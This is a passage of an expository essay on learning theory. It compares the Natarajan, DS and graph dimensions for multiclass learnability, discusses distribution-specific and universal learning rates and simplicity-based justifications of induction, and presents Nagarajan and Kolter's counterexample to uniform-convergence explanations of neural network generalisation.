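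Another ERM rule, given a sample of only blank badges, outputs the committee of everyone who is not in the sample. Suppose the town has a million people, all equally likely to be drawn, and no committee, so every badge is blank. After 1,000 examples, this rule predicts a list on at least 999,000 of the badges. Its training error is 0 and its risk is at least 0.999. The same happens with a larger sample if the town is large enough, so uniform convergence fails when the size of the town has no limit, although the problem is learnable.

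Learning is possible here because each member's label lists all the members. If members wore a badge that said only "member", this would be yes/no classification with every subset of the town as a hypothesis, and no rule could learn it, because meeting some members would reveal nothing about the rest of the town. With lists, the learner is uncertain only when it has met no members, and in that case members are probably rare.

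### Three ways to generalise the VC dimension

With more than two labels, the VC dimension has several generalisations, and they can differ.

The graph dimension is the largest number of points to which we can assign one reference label each so that, for every subset of the points, some hypothesis matches the reference labels on that subset and differs from them on every other point. In the committee problem, suppose everyone's reference label is "blank". For any subset of the town, the committee made up of everyone else leaves exactly that subset blank. The graph dimension is therefore the number of people in the town.

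The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of points to which we can assign two different labels each so that the hypotheses produce every combination. In the committee problem it is 1. For any two people, each person's pair of labels must include a list. If a hypothesis gives both people lists, both lists come from the same committee, so they are the same list, A. But A determines the second person's badge, so no hypothesis can give A to the first person and the other label to the second.

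Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, introduced what others now call the DS dimension, after their initials. Call the labels that a hypothesis gives to a set of points a pattern. The DS dimension is the largest number of points on which H produces a finite, non-empty set of patterns with the following property: for each pattern in the set and each point, the set contains another pattern that differs at that point and nowhere else. Such a set is called a pseudo-cube. An example on two points, from *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets*, consists of the six patterns

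(1,2), (3,2), (3,4), (5,4), (5,6), (1,6)

Each pattern in this list differs from the next at only one point, alternately the first point and the second, and the last pattern differs from the first pattern in the same way. A class consisting of these six hypotheses therefore has DS dimension 2. Its Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two labels of the first point both occur with the same two labels of the second.

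| Dimension | Committees in a town of n people | The six patterns | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | 1 | 1 | how hard it is to choose among a few labels |
| DS | 1 | 2 | learnability |
| Graph | n | 2 | uniform convergence and the worst ERM |

The graph dimension governs uniform convergence because it equals the VC dimension of the class of loss functions, which record only whether a hypothesis is right or wrong on each example. It also governs how many examples the worst ERM rule needs. Given points and reference labels as in the definition, an ERM rule may return a hypothesis that matches the reference labels on the sampled points and differs from them on all the others. Daniely and colleagues use this rule to show that the worst ERM needs at least order (g + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where g is the graph dimension, even when some hypothesis makes no errors.

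### Why the DS dimension decides learnability

A variant of the coin-tossing proof shows that no class of infinite DS dimension is learnable. Take 2m points on which H produces a pseudo-cube, and draw the true pattern uniformly at random from the pseudo-cube. At any point the sample misses, at least two labels would remain possible even if the learner knew the labels of all the other points, and these labels would be equally likely. The learner's prediction there is therefore wrong with probability at least one half, and the rest of the proof is the same as for two labels.

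The proof draws uniformly from a pseudo-cube, so the pseudo-cube must be finite. Finiteness matters because Brukhim and colleagues describe a learnable class in which, for every hypothesis and every point, another hypothesis differs from the first only at that point. The class relies on an endless supply of new labels.

For many years the Natarajan dimension was the main candidate for characterizing learnability, and Daniely and colleagues conjectured that it determines how many examples the best ERM needs. Brukhim and colleagues refuted this with a class that has Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, using a construction from topology. Their smaller example has three points, 27 labels and 54 patterns, which they draw as triangles on a surface with the labels at the corners.

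They also proved that every class of finite DS dimension is learnable. Their proof starts from the one-inclusion algorithm of David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Suppose the learner knows the labels of m points and must label one more. It lists the patterns that H produces on all m + 1 points and keeps those that agree with the known labels. These patterns differ only at the new point, and the learner picks one. Since each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of a mistake is the number of points at which the learner would pick a wrong pattern, divided by m + 1.

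If the DS dimension is d, the patterns on d + 1 points cannot contain a pseudo-cube, so some pattern has competitors at no more than d of the points. The rule rejects this pattern wherever it has competitors. We then delete the pattern from the list and repeat with the rest. The rule rejects each pattern at most d times, so it is right at least once in d + 1 attempts.

For d = 10 that is one correct answer in eleven, and the usual methods for improving a weak rule only work if the rule is right more than half the time. Brukhim and colleagues instead run the weak rule on many parts of the sample and collect its answers into a short list of labels for each point. The correct label is nearly always on the list, so the remaining problem is to choose among a few labels.

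### The gap between DS and DS^1.5

When some hypothesis makes no errors, the menu method needs about DS^1.5/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the known lower bound grows like DS/ε. For a DS dimension of 100, the two differ by a factor of ten. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that in any finite set of patterns, the average number of points at which a pattern has competitors is at most a constant times the DS dimension, however many points there are. If true, this would remove the difference.

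The conjecture is now a theorem, and the gap is closed. The first step was a sharper counting lemma, which *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* proved in 2026. With k labels and DS dimension d, a class produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1)·(k − 1) + … + C(n,d)·(k − 1)^d

patterns on n points. The older bound used the Natarajan dimension and had k(k − 1)/2 in place of k − 1. For 1,000 labels, 100 points and a dimension of 1, the new bound is about 100,000 and the old one about 50 million. The class of all patterns with at most d nonzero labels attains the new bound exactly.

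The proof uses polynomials. The real-valued functions on a set of patterns form a vector space whose dimension is the number of patterns. We treat the label at each point as a variable and consider the products of powers in which at most d variables appear, each with an exponent of at most k − 1. The number of these products equals the bound, so it is enough to show that they span the space. With more than d points, the patterns do not form a pseudo-cube, so some pattern has no competitor at some point, and so its labels at the other points identify it. By induction on the number of points, a combination of the allowed products equals 1 at this pattern and 0 at all the others. We delete the pattern and repeat until none are left. This gives as many independent functions as there are patterns, so the allowed products span the space.

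That paper still listed the gap as a central open question, and suggested that a combinatorial proof of the lemma might help settle it. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, settled the question and proved the 2014 conjecture by building on the algebraic approach instead. When some hypothesis makes no errors, 9.64·(DS + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough. For a DS dimension of 100, with ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 20,000. The learning rule takes a majority vote of one-inclusion predictors, each trained on a longer initial part of the sample than the one before.

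### Rules that have to leave the class

The one-inclusion algorithm may return a classifier outside H. In yes/no classification, allowing this reduces the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order ln(1/ε). With unlimited labels, some classes can be learned only by algorithms that are allowed to return a classifier outside H.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show this by allowing only committees that contain exactly half the town. The rule that predicts a blank badge for everyone until a member appears in the sample still learns from ln(1/δ)/ε examples. But its all-blank prediction is no longer a hypothesis in H, because the empty committee is now excluded.

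A rule that must return a hypothesis in H has to name half the town as the committee. Suppose the town has a million people, the true committee is chosen at random, and the sample contains only non-members. A sample of 1,000 blank badges identifies at most 1,000 non-members. About half of the remaining people are members, and the sample gives no information about which. Whichever 500,000 people the rule names, about half of them are non-members, so it mislabels about half of all non-members and has a risk of about 0.5. The number of examples such a rule needs grows in proportion to the town's population. For an infinite version of the class, no rule that must return a hypothesis in H learns.

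Work on classification with many labels therefore lets a rule return any classifier and compares that classifier's risk with the lowest risk in H. In Vapnik's general setting, a rule must return a member of H, so the infinite version is not learnable in that sense. The stability theorem applies only to learning with this restriction.

Being able to minimise training error is not enough for learning either. In *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, Daskalakis and Golowich (2024) consider a learner that does not know H and can access it only by submitting datasets to an oracle, which returns a hypothesis in H with the lowest training error on each. In yes/no classification, submitting the training sample once is enough. With many labels, they prove that for any number q, no algorithm that draws q examples and submits q examples in total can learn every class of DS dimension 1.

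In the proof, the true labelling h* assigns random labels to 16q points. Besides h*, the class contains one hypothesis for each choice of at most q points. It agrees with h* on the chosen points and gives all the others a single label, which no other hypothesis uses for its unchosen points. With high probability, whatever dataset the algorithm submits, some hypothesis whose chosen points all lie in the sample has the lowest training error, and the oracle returns it. The oracle's answers therefore contain no information about h* at the unseen points, which make up at least 15/16 of the total. Guessing the labels of those points is almost certain to fail, because the construction has about 10²⁶ labels for q = 10.

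Someone who knows the class can learn it as the committee does, by predicting h* until a private label appears. So the algorithm fails because it lacks knowledge of H that the oracle's answers do not provide.

### What survives with finitely many labels

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 1995 that, with k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension. The DS dimension always lies between the two. For any finite k, the three dimensions are therefore either all finite or all infinite, and uniform convergence, learnability and the success of every ERM are equivalent again.

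The worst ERM can need about ln k times as many examples as the best rule. For a thousand labels, the formula limits the graph dimension to at most 47 times the Natarajan dimension. The ratio does grow with log k in the committee problem, where a town of 20 people has 2²⁰ labels, a graph dimension of 20 and a Natarajan dimension of 1.

The number of labels k also affects how many examples ERM needs on classes that people use in practice. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz study linear classifiers with d parameters, where an efficient rule needs order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples however many labels there are. For some of these classes, the worst ERM needs at least order (d·ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε. The result of Daskalakis and Golowich implies that methods that use only an ERM oracle cannot avoid most of this dependence on k, since even at Natarajan dimension 1 they need roughly ln k/ln ln k examples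 or submissions.

Daniely and colleagues show that if an ERM predicts only labels that occur in its sample, the number of labels hardly matters, and a finite Natarajan dimension is enough for it to learn even when there are infinitely many labels. But H may not contain a hypothesis that uses only those labels and fits the sample as well as the best one in H. The class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension cannot have an ERM of this kind, since that ERM would learn a class that is not learnable.

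When the number of labels is finite, many other dimensions also decide learnability. In *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) study a known family of these dimensions, which includes the graph and Natarajan dimensions, and prove that the DS dimension does not belong to it. They also require the learner to be a computer program that always halts. Under this requirement, with finitely many labels, a computable version of the Natarajan dimension decides learnability, and some classes that are learnable in the ordinary sense are not learnable by any such program.

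### When no hypothesis is perfect

After 2022, the Natarajan dimension seemed to matter only for finitely many labels. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, showed that it still determines how many examples are needed for high accuracy when no hypothesis in H is perfect. With Pabbaraju's improvement, the number is, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed confidence,

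Nat/ε² + DS/ε

and no rule can do better in general. Suppose the Natarajan dimension is 10 and the DS dimension 1,000. For ε = 0.1, the terms are 1,000 and 10,000, so the DS dimension dominates. They are equal at ε = 0.01, and at ε = 0.001 the Natarajan term is ten times larger.

The two terms correspond to two stages of the method. It first learns a short list of possible labels for each point, which takes about DS/ε examples, and then learns to choose from the list, which takes about Nat/ε² examples.

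A menu can often contain the correct label and still be useless. Cohen and colleagues give an example with labels from 0 to K, where each hypothesis predicts one fixed label. Take K = 100, and let the correct label be 0 a third of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the others. The best hypothesis always predicts 0 and is right a third of the time. A menu of the labels 1 to 100 contains the correct label two thirds of the time, but a rule that chooses from it is right less than 1% of the time. For every hypothesis in H, the menu must therefore nearly always include that hypothesis's prediction when the prediction is correct.

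Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, filled in the cases between a perfect hypothesis and a poor one. If the lowest risk in H is L*, the best possible excess risk with m examples is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(L*·Nat/m) + DS/m

The proof checker Lean has verified their main theorems. With the same dimensions as before and a million examples, the DS term is 0.001. The Natarajan term is 0.002 if the best hypothesis is wrong 40% of the time, but only 0.0001 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Their rule does not require L* as an input, and its guarantee does not depend on the number of labels, as long as that number is finite. But the theorem covers only how the error depends on the number of examples, and the rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

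## Learning under one distribution when the problem is not learnable

The sample sizes in the last section had to be large enough for every distribution, but someone training a classifier faces only one. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, remark that learnability is strict, so a problem may not be learnable even when an algorithm generalises well on it under simple distributions. They explain that learnability requires an algorithm to do well under all distributions, including complex ones, and an algorithm that does well under one may fail under another.

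A problem is learnable only if some rule converges at a single rate that goes to zero and holds for every distribution. If a problem is not learnable, then for every rule and every rate that goes to zero, some distribution makes the rule converge more slowly than that rate at some sample size, but that distribution may not be the one the learner has.

If we fix D first and ask whether some rule does well under it, the answer is always yes, because one rule ignores the data and returns the best hypothesis for D. A claim about learning under one distribution is therefore informative only if we fix the rule before D, or if the same rule must do well under a whole collection of distributions.

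### Blocks of points

The points lie in separate blocks, with one point in the first, two in the second, three in the third and so on. The class H contains every hypothesis that labels the points of one block in any way and labels all other points 0. H shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and, by the coin-tossing proof, it is not learnable. Our rule memorises the sample and answers 0 for any point it has not seen.

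Let D be uniform over a block of k points, and let a fair coin fix the label of each point. The rule is wrong about a fresh point exactly when the point is missing from the sample of m points, which has probability (1 − 1/k)^m, and its label is 1, which has probability ½. The expected error is therefore ½(1 − 1/k)^m.

| Examples | Block of 10 points | Block of 1,000 points | Block of 100,000 points |
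|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.45 | 0.4995 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.18 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.00002 | 0.45 |

The error goes to zero down every column, so the rule is consistent under each of these distributions. Along every row the error approaches one half as the blocks grow, so no single rate holds for all the columns. The training error is 0 throughout, so the generalisation gap equals the risk. With 100 examples the rule generalises well on the block of 10 and badly on the block of 1,000, although the VC dimension of H is the same in both cases.

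Restricting H to the hypotheses that the rule can return under D can make the class learnable. On the block of 10, there are at most 1,024 such hypotheses, and for a class of that size the union bound gives a margin of 0.23 with 100 examples. But Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that in one problem, where gradient descent trains a linear classifier, even this smaller class is not learnable. They use a harder distribution that puts half its probability on D and the other half on m points with flipped labels. Some hypothesis in the smaller class fits both halves almost perfectly, but m examples include at most about three quarters of the flipped points. Nagarajan and Kolter estimate that a rule trained on those examples has an error of at least 1/16, however large m is.

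### When the learner knows how the points are distributed

In 1991 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai studied a learner who knows the distribution of the points but not how they are labelled. They measured the distance between two hypotheses by the probability that the two disagree on a fresh point. A class is learnable in this setting exactly when it has a finite cover for every ε, meaning a finite list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within ε of one on the list.

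A finite cover is enough because the learner can run ERM on the cover, where the union bound applies. A finite cover is also necessary. Once the points are drawn, their m yes/no labels form at most 2^m patterns, so a deterministic rule can return at most 2^m hypotheses. Suppose H contains N hypotheses, any two of which disagree with probability above 2ε. Each returned hypothesis is within ε of at most one of them, so the rule succeeds for at most 2^m of the N. It therefore needs about log₂ N examples to succeed for most of them, and no number of examples is enough if N can be arbitrarily large.

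The block class has a finite cover under every distribution. The blocks after some block have total probability below ε, so any hypothesis that labels points in one of them 1 is within ε of the hypothesis that labels everything 0. Only finitely many other hypotheses remain. A learner who knows the distribution can therefore learn the class despite its infinite VC dimension.

Knowing the distribution does not help with the sine rules. Suppose the points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule with a = 2^k·π labels a point by its k-th binary digit, and the digits of a random number behave like independent coin tosses. Any two of these infinitely many rules disagree on half of all points, so the class has no finite cover.

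### Sample sizes that depend on the target

A learner who does not know the distribution cannot choose the right cover. Nonuniform learnability, which Benedek and Itai proposed in 1988, avoids this problem because it lets the sample size depend on the target hypothesis but not on D. When some hypothesis in H is perfect, our rule on the blocks has a guarantee of this kind. If the perfect hypothesis labels a block of k points, the rule can be wrong only about those points. A point of probability p adds at most p(1 − p)^m to the expected error, which is at most 1/(em). The expected error is therefore at most k/(em), whatever the distribution. Reducing it to 1% takes at most 368 examples if k is 10 and 36,788 if k is 1,000. But the learner does not know k, so it cannot tell in advance how many examples to collect.

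As Sterkenburg explains, a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The block class is such a union, with one class H_k for each block, but the class of all labellings of the whole numbers is not. Suppose it were the union of H₁, H₂ and so on, each of finite VC dimension. Choose disjoint finite sets of whole numbers, one for each n, so that the nth set has more members than the VC dimension of H_n. Then H_n must miss some labelling of the nth set. A labelling of all the whole numbers that agrees with the missed labelling on every set belongs to none of the classes, which contradicts the assumption. For the class of all labellings, the memorising rule is consistent under every distribution, but no rule has a sample size that depends on the target but not on the distribution.

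Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis described in 1974, learns any such union. The learner gives each class a weight w(k), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allows the class a failure probability of w(k)·δ instead of δ. On the blocks, H_k has 2^k members. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every hypothesis in every H_k is then within

ε_k = √( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/w(k)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

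of its true error. The rule returns the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and ε_k. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε_k is 0.028 for the block of 10 and 0.189 for the block of 1,000. If the learner had known the right block beforehand, the margins would have been 0.023 and 0.187, so searching through all the blocks costs little.

ERM cannot replace this rule. Sterkenburg proves that ERM does not nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension, because it fits noise. Suppose D is uniform over a block of 2m points, and each of the m examples in the sample independently has the label 1 with probability 1/3. The best hypothesis labels everything 0 and has a risk of 1/3. About 30% of the points occur exactly once in the sample, a third of them with the label 1. ERM predicts 1 at those points, which raises the probability of error at each from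 1/3 to 2/3. This alone gives an excess risk of about 0.03 at every sample size. Structural risk minimisation does not fit the noise, because ε_k exceeds 0.83 for a block of that size, while fitting the noise lowers the training error by at most about 1/3.

### Learning curves for one distribution at a time

A further relaxation lets the speed of learning depend on D as well. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues, fixes a distribution and follows the expected error as the sample grows. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, summarise its main result, which is that when some hypothesis is perfect, the best possible rule's error falls exponentially, like 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class. The constants may depend on D.

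The block class is not learnable, but it belongs to the exponential group. If p is the smallest nonzero probability of any point in the block that the perfect hypothesis labels, our rule has an expected error of at most (1 − p)^m.

This speed depends on how the rule treats unseen points. Another ERM looks for a block where it has seen only zeros and labels the unseen points there 1. Suppose all the true labels are 0, and D gives probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to a sequence of blocks, spread evenly within each block. When the sample has as many examples as the j-th of these blocks has points, about 60% or more of that block is still unseen, so this ERM can have an error of about 0.6/2^j. We can make the j-th block as large as we like, so this error can occur at arbitrarily large sample sizes. For any rate that goes to zero, some distribution of this kind makes this ERM's error larger than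 that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

Hanneke and Xu derive the rates of the worst ERM when no hypothesis has to be perfect. The table gives their results for classes with at least three hypotheses.

| Class | One rate for every distribution | Each distribution separately |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/√m | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√m | faster than 1/√m, but possibly only just |
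| Infinite VC dimension | none | arbitrarily slow or worse |

The contrast in the first row also appears when a learner must predict the more common side of a coin. If the coin shows heads 60% of the time, the majority of 1,000 tosses is wrong with probability at most about 2 in a billion, and this probability falls exponentially with further tosses. If it shows heads 51% of the time, the majority is wrong about 26% of the time. The worst coin for a given number of tosses is so close to fair that its bias is hard to detect from them, and this coin changes as the sample grows. A rate that holds for every distribution must cover all these coins, whereas a learning curve describes only one.

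The two standards can also favour different rules. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies regression with the squared loss, where the learner sees m examples and competes with the best of M given functions. The best rate that holds for all distributions at once is of order ln(M)/m, but a rule that must return one of the M functions can do no better than order √(ln(M)/m). With 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this is 0.026 instead of 0.0007. A rule has to average several functions to reach the better rate. Averaging helps because the squared error of an averaged prediction is lower than the average squared error by the variance of the predictions. Under any fixed distribution, however, ERM picks the best function with a probability of failure that falls exponentially in m.

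Høgsgaard and colleagues show that several common methods of averaging lose this exponential speed. Q-aggregation achieves both guarantees. It weights the functions by minimising a mixture of the training error of their average and the average of their training errors. If the list of functions is infinite, improving one guarantee beyond a certain point unavoidably weakens the other.

Nearest neighbours, a familiar rule, labels a case by majority vote among the k most similar training cases. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that its risk approaches that of the best possible classifier under every distribution, provided that k grows without bound as the sample size m grows and k/m tends to zero. No single rate of convergence holds for all distributions, for the same reason as with the memorising rule. If an interval is divided into a million equal strips and a fair coin flip decides the label of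 each, a rule that copies the label of the nearest of 1,000 examples is wrong almost half the time. The same happens with larger samples if the strips are finer.

### Two meanings of "simple distribution"

Nagarajan and Kolter use "simple" informally. In their simple distribution, a straight boundary separates the two labels, and their complex distributions mix in points with flipped labels. For the blocks, a simple distribution would be one whose block is small compared with the sample. Whether a distribution is simple in this sense depends partly on the rule and the number of examples.

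In 1991, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi defined "simple" distributions using the universal distribution of algorithmic information theory. The universal distribution gives each object x the probability u(x) that a universal computer prints x when coin tosses determine the bits of its program, so objects with short programs are likely. A distribution P is simple if there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c·u(x) for every x. Every distribution that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy is simple.

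Because P gives no point more than c times its probability under u, a hypothesis with error at most ε/c under u has error at most ε under P. Li and Vitányi used this to prove, for discrete points, that a class is learnable under every simple distribution exactly when it is learnable under u, provided that the training examples come from u. The sample size depends on c, which has no upper limit across the simple distributions.

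The uniform distribution over the block of 100,000 points is simple in Li and Vitányi's sense, because a very short program computes it, yet with 100 examples the memorising rule does hardly better than chance on it. The coin-tossing proof uses only uniform distributions over finite sets of labelled points, and these are all simple in the same sense. So the block class is still not learnable if we demand one rate for all simple distributions.

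Learning can also succeed under a distribution that is not simple. Choose distinct whole numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on such that u(x_j) is below 4^−j, which is always possible because the values of u add up to at most 1. Let P(x_j) be 2^−j. Then P(x_j) is more than 2^j times u(x_j), so no constant multiple of u bounds P, and P is not simple. Yet a few points have nearly all the probability, and with 100 examples the memorising rule has an expected error below 1.5%, whatever the labels.

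### What makes a rule suit a distribution

On the block of 10, the rule succeeds because the sample contains practically every point. It can also succeed on the block of 1,000 with only 100 examples if its guess of 0 for unseen points is usually right. If 1% of the labels there are 1, the rule is wrong 0.9% of the time, but if 99% are 1, it is wrong 90% of the time. A rule that guesses the more common label in its sample would handle both cases, but it does no better than other rules when fair coin flips determine the labels.

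The sample cannot supply the assumption about unseen points, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what could justify it. Sterkenburg starts from what he calls model-relative guarantees, which require the learner to keep H simple, in the sense of a low VC dimension. Knowledge of the subject has to limit how much the learner simplifies H, because a very simple class may contain no good hypothesis. In an earlier paper, Sterkenburg places this view in a tradition in the philosophy of science that is concerned with how to proceed rationally from one's current beliefs, without seeking absolute justification.

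One objection is that the argument is circular. The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity only stands in for particular facts about the subject, and is a mistake if those facts differ. A comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seems to support him. Their bounds for structural risk minimisation are better than those for ERM when the truth lies in the simpler class, and worse when it lies in the more complex class.

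Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain from a preference for simplicity is larger than the possible loss. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, equal weights and 95% confidence, if the best hypothesis already lies in the 25th class, the bound on excess risk for structural risk minimisation is about 44% smaller than the bound for ERM on the largest class. If it lies only in the 100th, the bound is about 2% larger. The preference is thus a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that the truth is simple. He concedes that this helps little if the learner is unlucky and the bound for ERM was already too weak to be useful. In that case, he argues, the rule returns either a hypothesis with a high training error or one from a late class, which the learner can take as a signal to choose different classes.

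Sterkenburg stresses that the guarantees hold only for classes that the learner chose before seeing the sample, so a second attempt needs fresh data or a share of the failure probability δ set aside beforehand. The argument from unequal gains also works for any order of preference. In the blocks example, a learner could give half the total weight to one arbitrary labelling of the block of 1,000 and halve all the other weights. With 10,000 examples, the margin for that labelling drops from 0.189 to 0.015, and the margins for the others barely change. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory does not determine which order is best.

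### Relative to what the learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues want a justification that does not rest on such a choice. They showed by counting functions that earlier problems cannot supply the missing bias, and the same argument applies to natural selection. If equally many creatures compute each possible function at first, those that survive a few tests do no better than chance on a new input.

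Their own proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs. Each additional bit in a program's description halves its weight. Suppose program i has weight w_i and gives the observed data x the probability ν_i(x). The mixture then gives x a probability of at least w_i·ν_i(x). Under the log loss, the total loss on x is the negative logarithm of the probability given to x, so

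loss of the mixture − loss of program i ≤ log₂(1/w_i)

The right-hand side is the length of the program's description in bits. If the description is 1,000 bits long, the program's total loss can be at most 1,000 bits lower than the mixture's, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. The bound holds for every sequence of data and needs no assumption about a distribution.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so it is again unclear which predictors count as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let programs consult a store of everything the learner can already reach, such as software libraries and the contents of the web. A program can then include the full text of *Hamlet* by using a short download command. The resulting bias favours predictors that are accessible to the learner. They prove that a rival can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if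 the rival's code contains information about the data that the store lacks, and that a short program cannot be expected to generate such information.

This guarantee compares the mixture with its rivals and, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, does not ensure accurate predictions. If fair coins label the block of 1,000, the mixture can only guess at unseen points, and so can every rival that has no access to the labels. Sterkenburg's guarantee is also a comparison, with the best hypothesis in a class that the learner picked. Ebtekar and colleagues make a more demanding comparison, with any predictor that the learner could realistically obtain, but the learner's distribution may still have no pattern that any of these predictors can find.

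The choice of computer remains a difficulty. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitably chosen reference computer, a universal mixture can spread its probability in any way over sequences of a given length. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that people share enough common tools to agree on a reasonable computer, and that the store can supply the rest. This is plausible in practice, but the agreement does not follow from the mathematics.

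No program can compute the mixture exactly, either. An approximation that divides its running time among all programs can compete with those that are both fast and short, but the time it needs grows exponentially with their length. Ebtekar and colleagues cite what they call preliminary evidence that practical systems behave somewhat like the mixture. The evidence is a proof that a wide neural network with random weights disproportionately often computes a function that a much narrower network could also compute.

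For learning theory, the most serious limit is that the bound needs the log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. Under the 0–1 loss a predictor must choose one label, and a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam defeats the mixture. In Putnam's sequence, each bit is the opposite of the one that the mixture considers more likely. The mixture is then wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1", both very short programs, is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires the mixture itself, which no program can compute. They suggest that a weaker bound may hold for other losses, but they have not proved one, so their guarantee does not yet extend to the error rates that define learnability in classification.

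## Whether uniform convergence can explain one algorithm's success

Once we fix both the rule and the distribution D, learnability is no longer at issue. If the rule generalises under D, the training error of the hypothesis it returns is close to that hypothesis's risk. We can still ask whether uniform convergence explains this when we apply it only to the hypotheses that the rule returns under D.

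Neural networks made the question pressing. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit random labels perfectly. The same kind of network also fits real labels perfectly, and then it does well on new cases. If a class of networks can match any labels on m points, it shatters those points, and the 1971 bound for the class is above 1. The class is the same in both experiments, so its richness cannot explain why the gap is small for real labels and large for random ones.

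Many researchers concluded that the explanation must lie in the training. Gradient descent tends to find some of the networks that fit the data and not others, which they call implicit bias. If it usually finds networks with small weights, for example, then uniform convergence over those networks might be enough to explain its success.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether bounds of this kind follow the test error as the sample grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using SGD on one image at a time. They stopped when, on 99% of the training images, the network's output for the correct digit exceeded its output for every other digit by a margin of at least 10.

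The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. The examined bounds, published by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues and by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, grew as m^0.68. With ten times as many examples, the test error falls by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds grow by a factor of about 4.8.

These bounds have √m in the denominator, but the numerator grows faster. It contains the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch an input), which grew in proportion to m, and the distance between the trained weights and their starting values, which grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Measuring the distance from a better centre would not help, because networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples also ended up further apart as m grew.

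An older bound, based on the number of parameters, is of order depth × width/√m. It falls at about the right rate as m grows, but for this network and 60,000 images it is about 21, ignoring constants, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The newer bounds replaced the parameter count with norms that seemed unproblematic but depend on m. These bounds behave better with larger batches, so the growth with m is not universal.

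### The tightest bound for one algorithm

A poor bound might result only from a poor choice of class, so Nagarajan and Kolter defined the best bound that any choice of class could give. For a collection of samples with probability at least 1 − δ under D, they keep only the hypotheses that the rule returns on those samples. They then take the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over every pairing of these hypotheses with samples in the collection. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest such value over all collections with probability at least 1 − δ.

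They then built a problem in which a rule has a tiny test error but this bound is nearly 1. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part x₂ has N coordinates, where N is much larger than m. Each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/N, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32.

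The rule trains a linear classifier by starting with zero weights and taking one gradient step per example. The final weights are 2mu on the signal part and Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right when its output multiplied by the label is positive. The table gives this product for 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates.

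| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training sample | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| Fresh | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| In the training sample, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights contain each training example's noise vector, which adds its squared length, 32, to the output on that example. The noise vectors of other examples are nearly at right angles to it and add only a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the training error is 0. On a fresh example, the noise contributes only this random amount, which outweighs the signal about 0.004% of the time, so the risk is about 0.00004.

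Let S′ be the training sample S with the sign of every noise part reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a sample as S.

This makes the bound nearly 1 for any collection of samples. S and S′ have the same distribution, so each falls outside the collection with probability at most δ. The classifier trained on S has an unusually large risk with probability at most δ, and it classifies at least one point of S′ correctly with probability below δ. If δ is at most 1/4, these four probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some S and S′ none of the four events happens. The classifier trained on that S belongs to the class and has a risk of almost 0, but S′ belongs to the collection and the classifier's empirical risk on it is 1.

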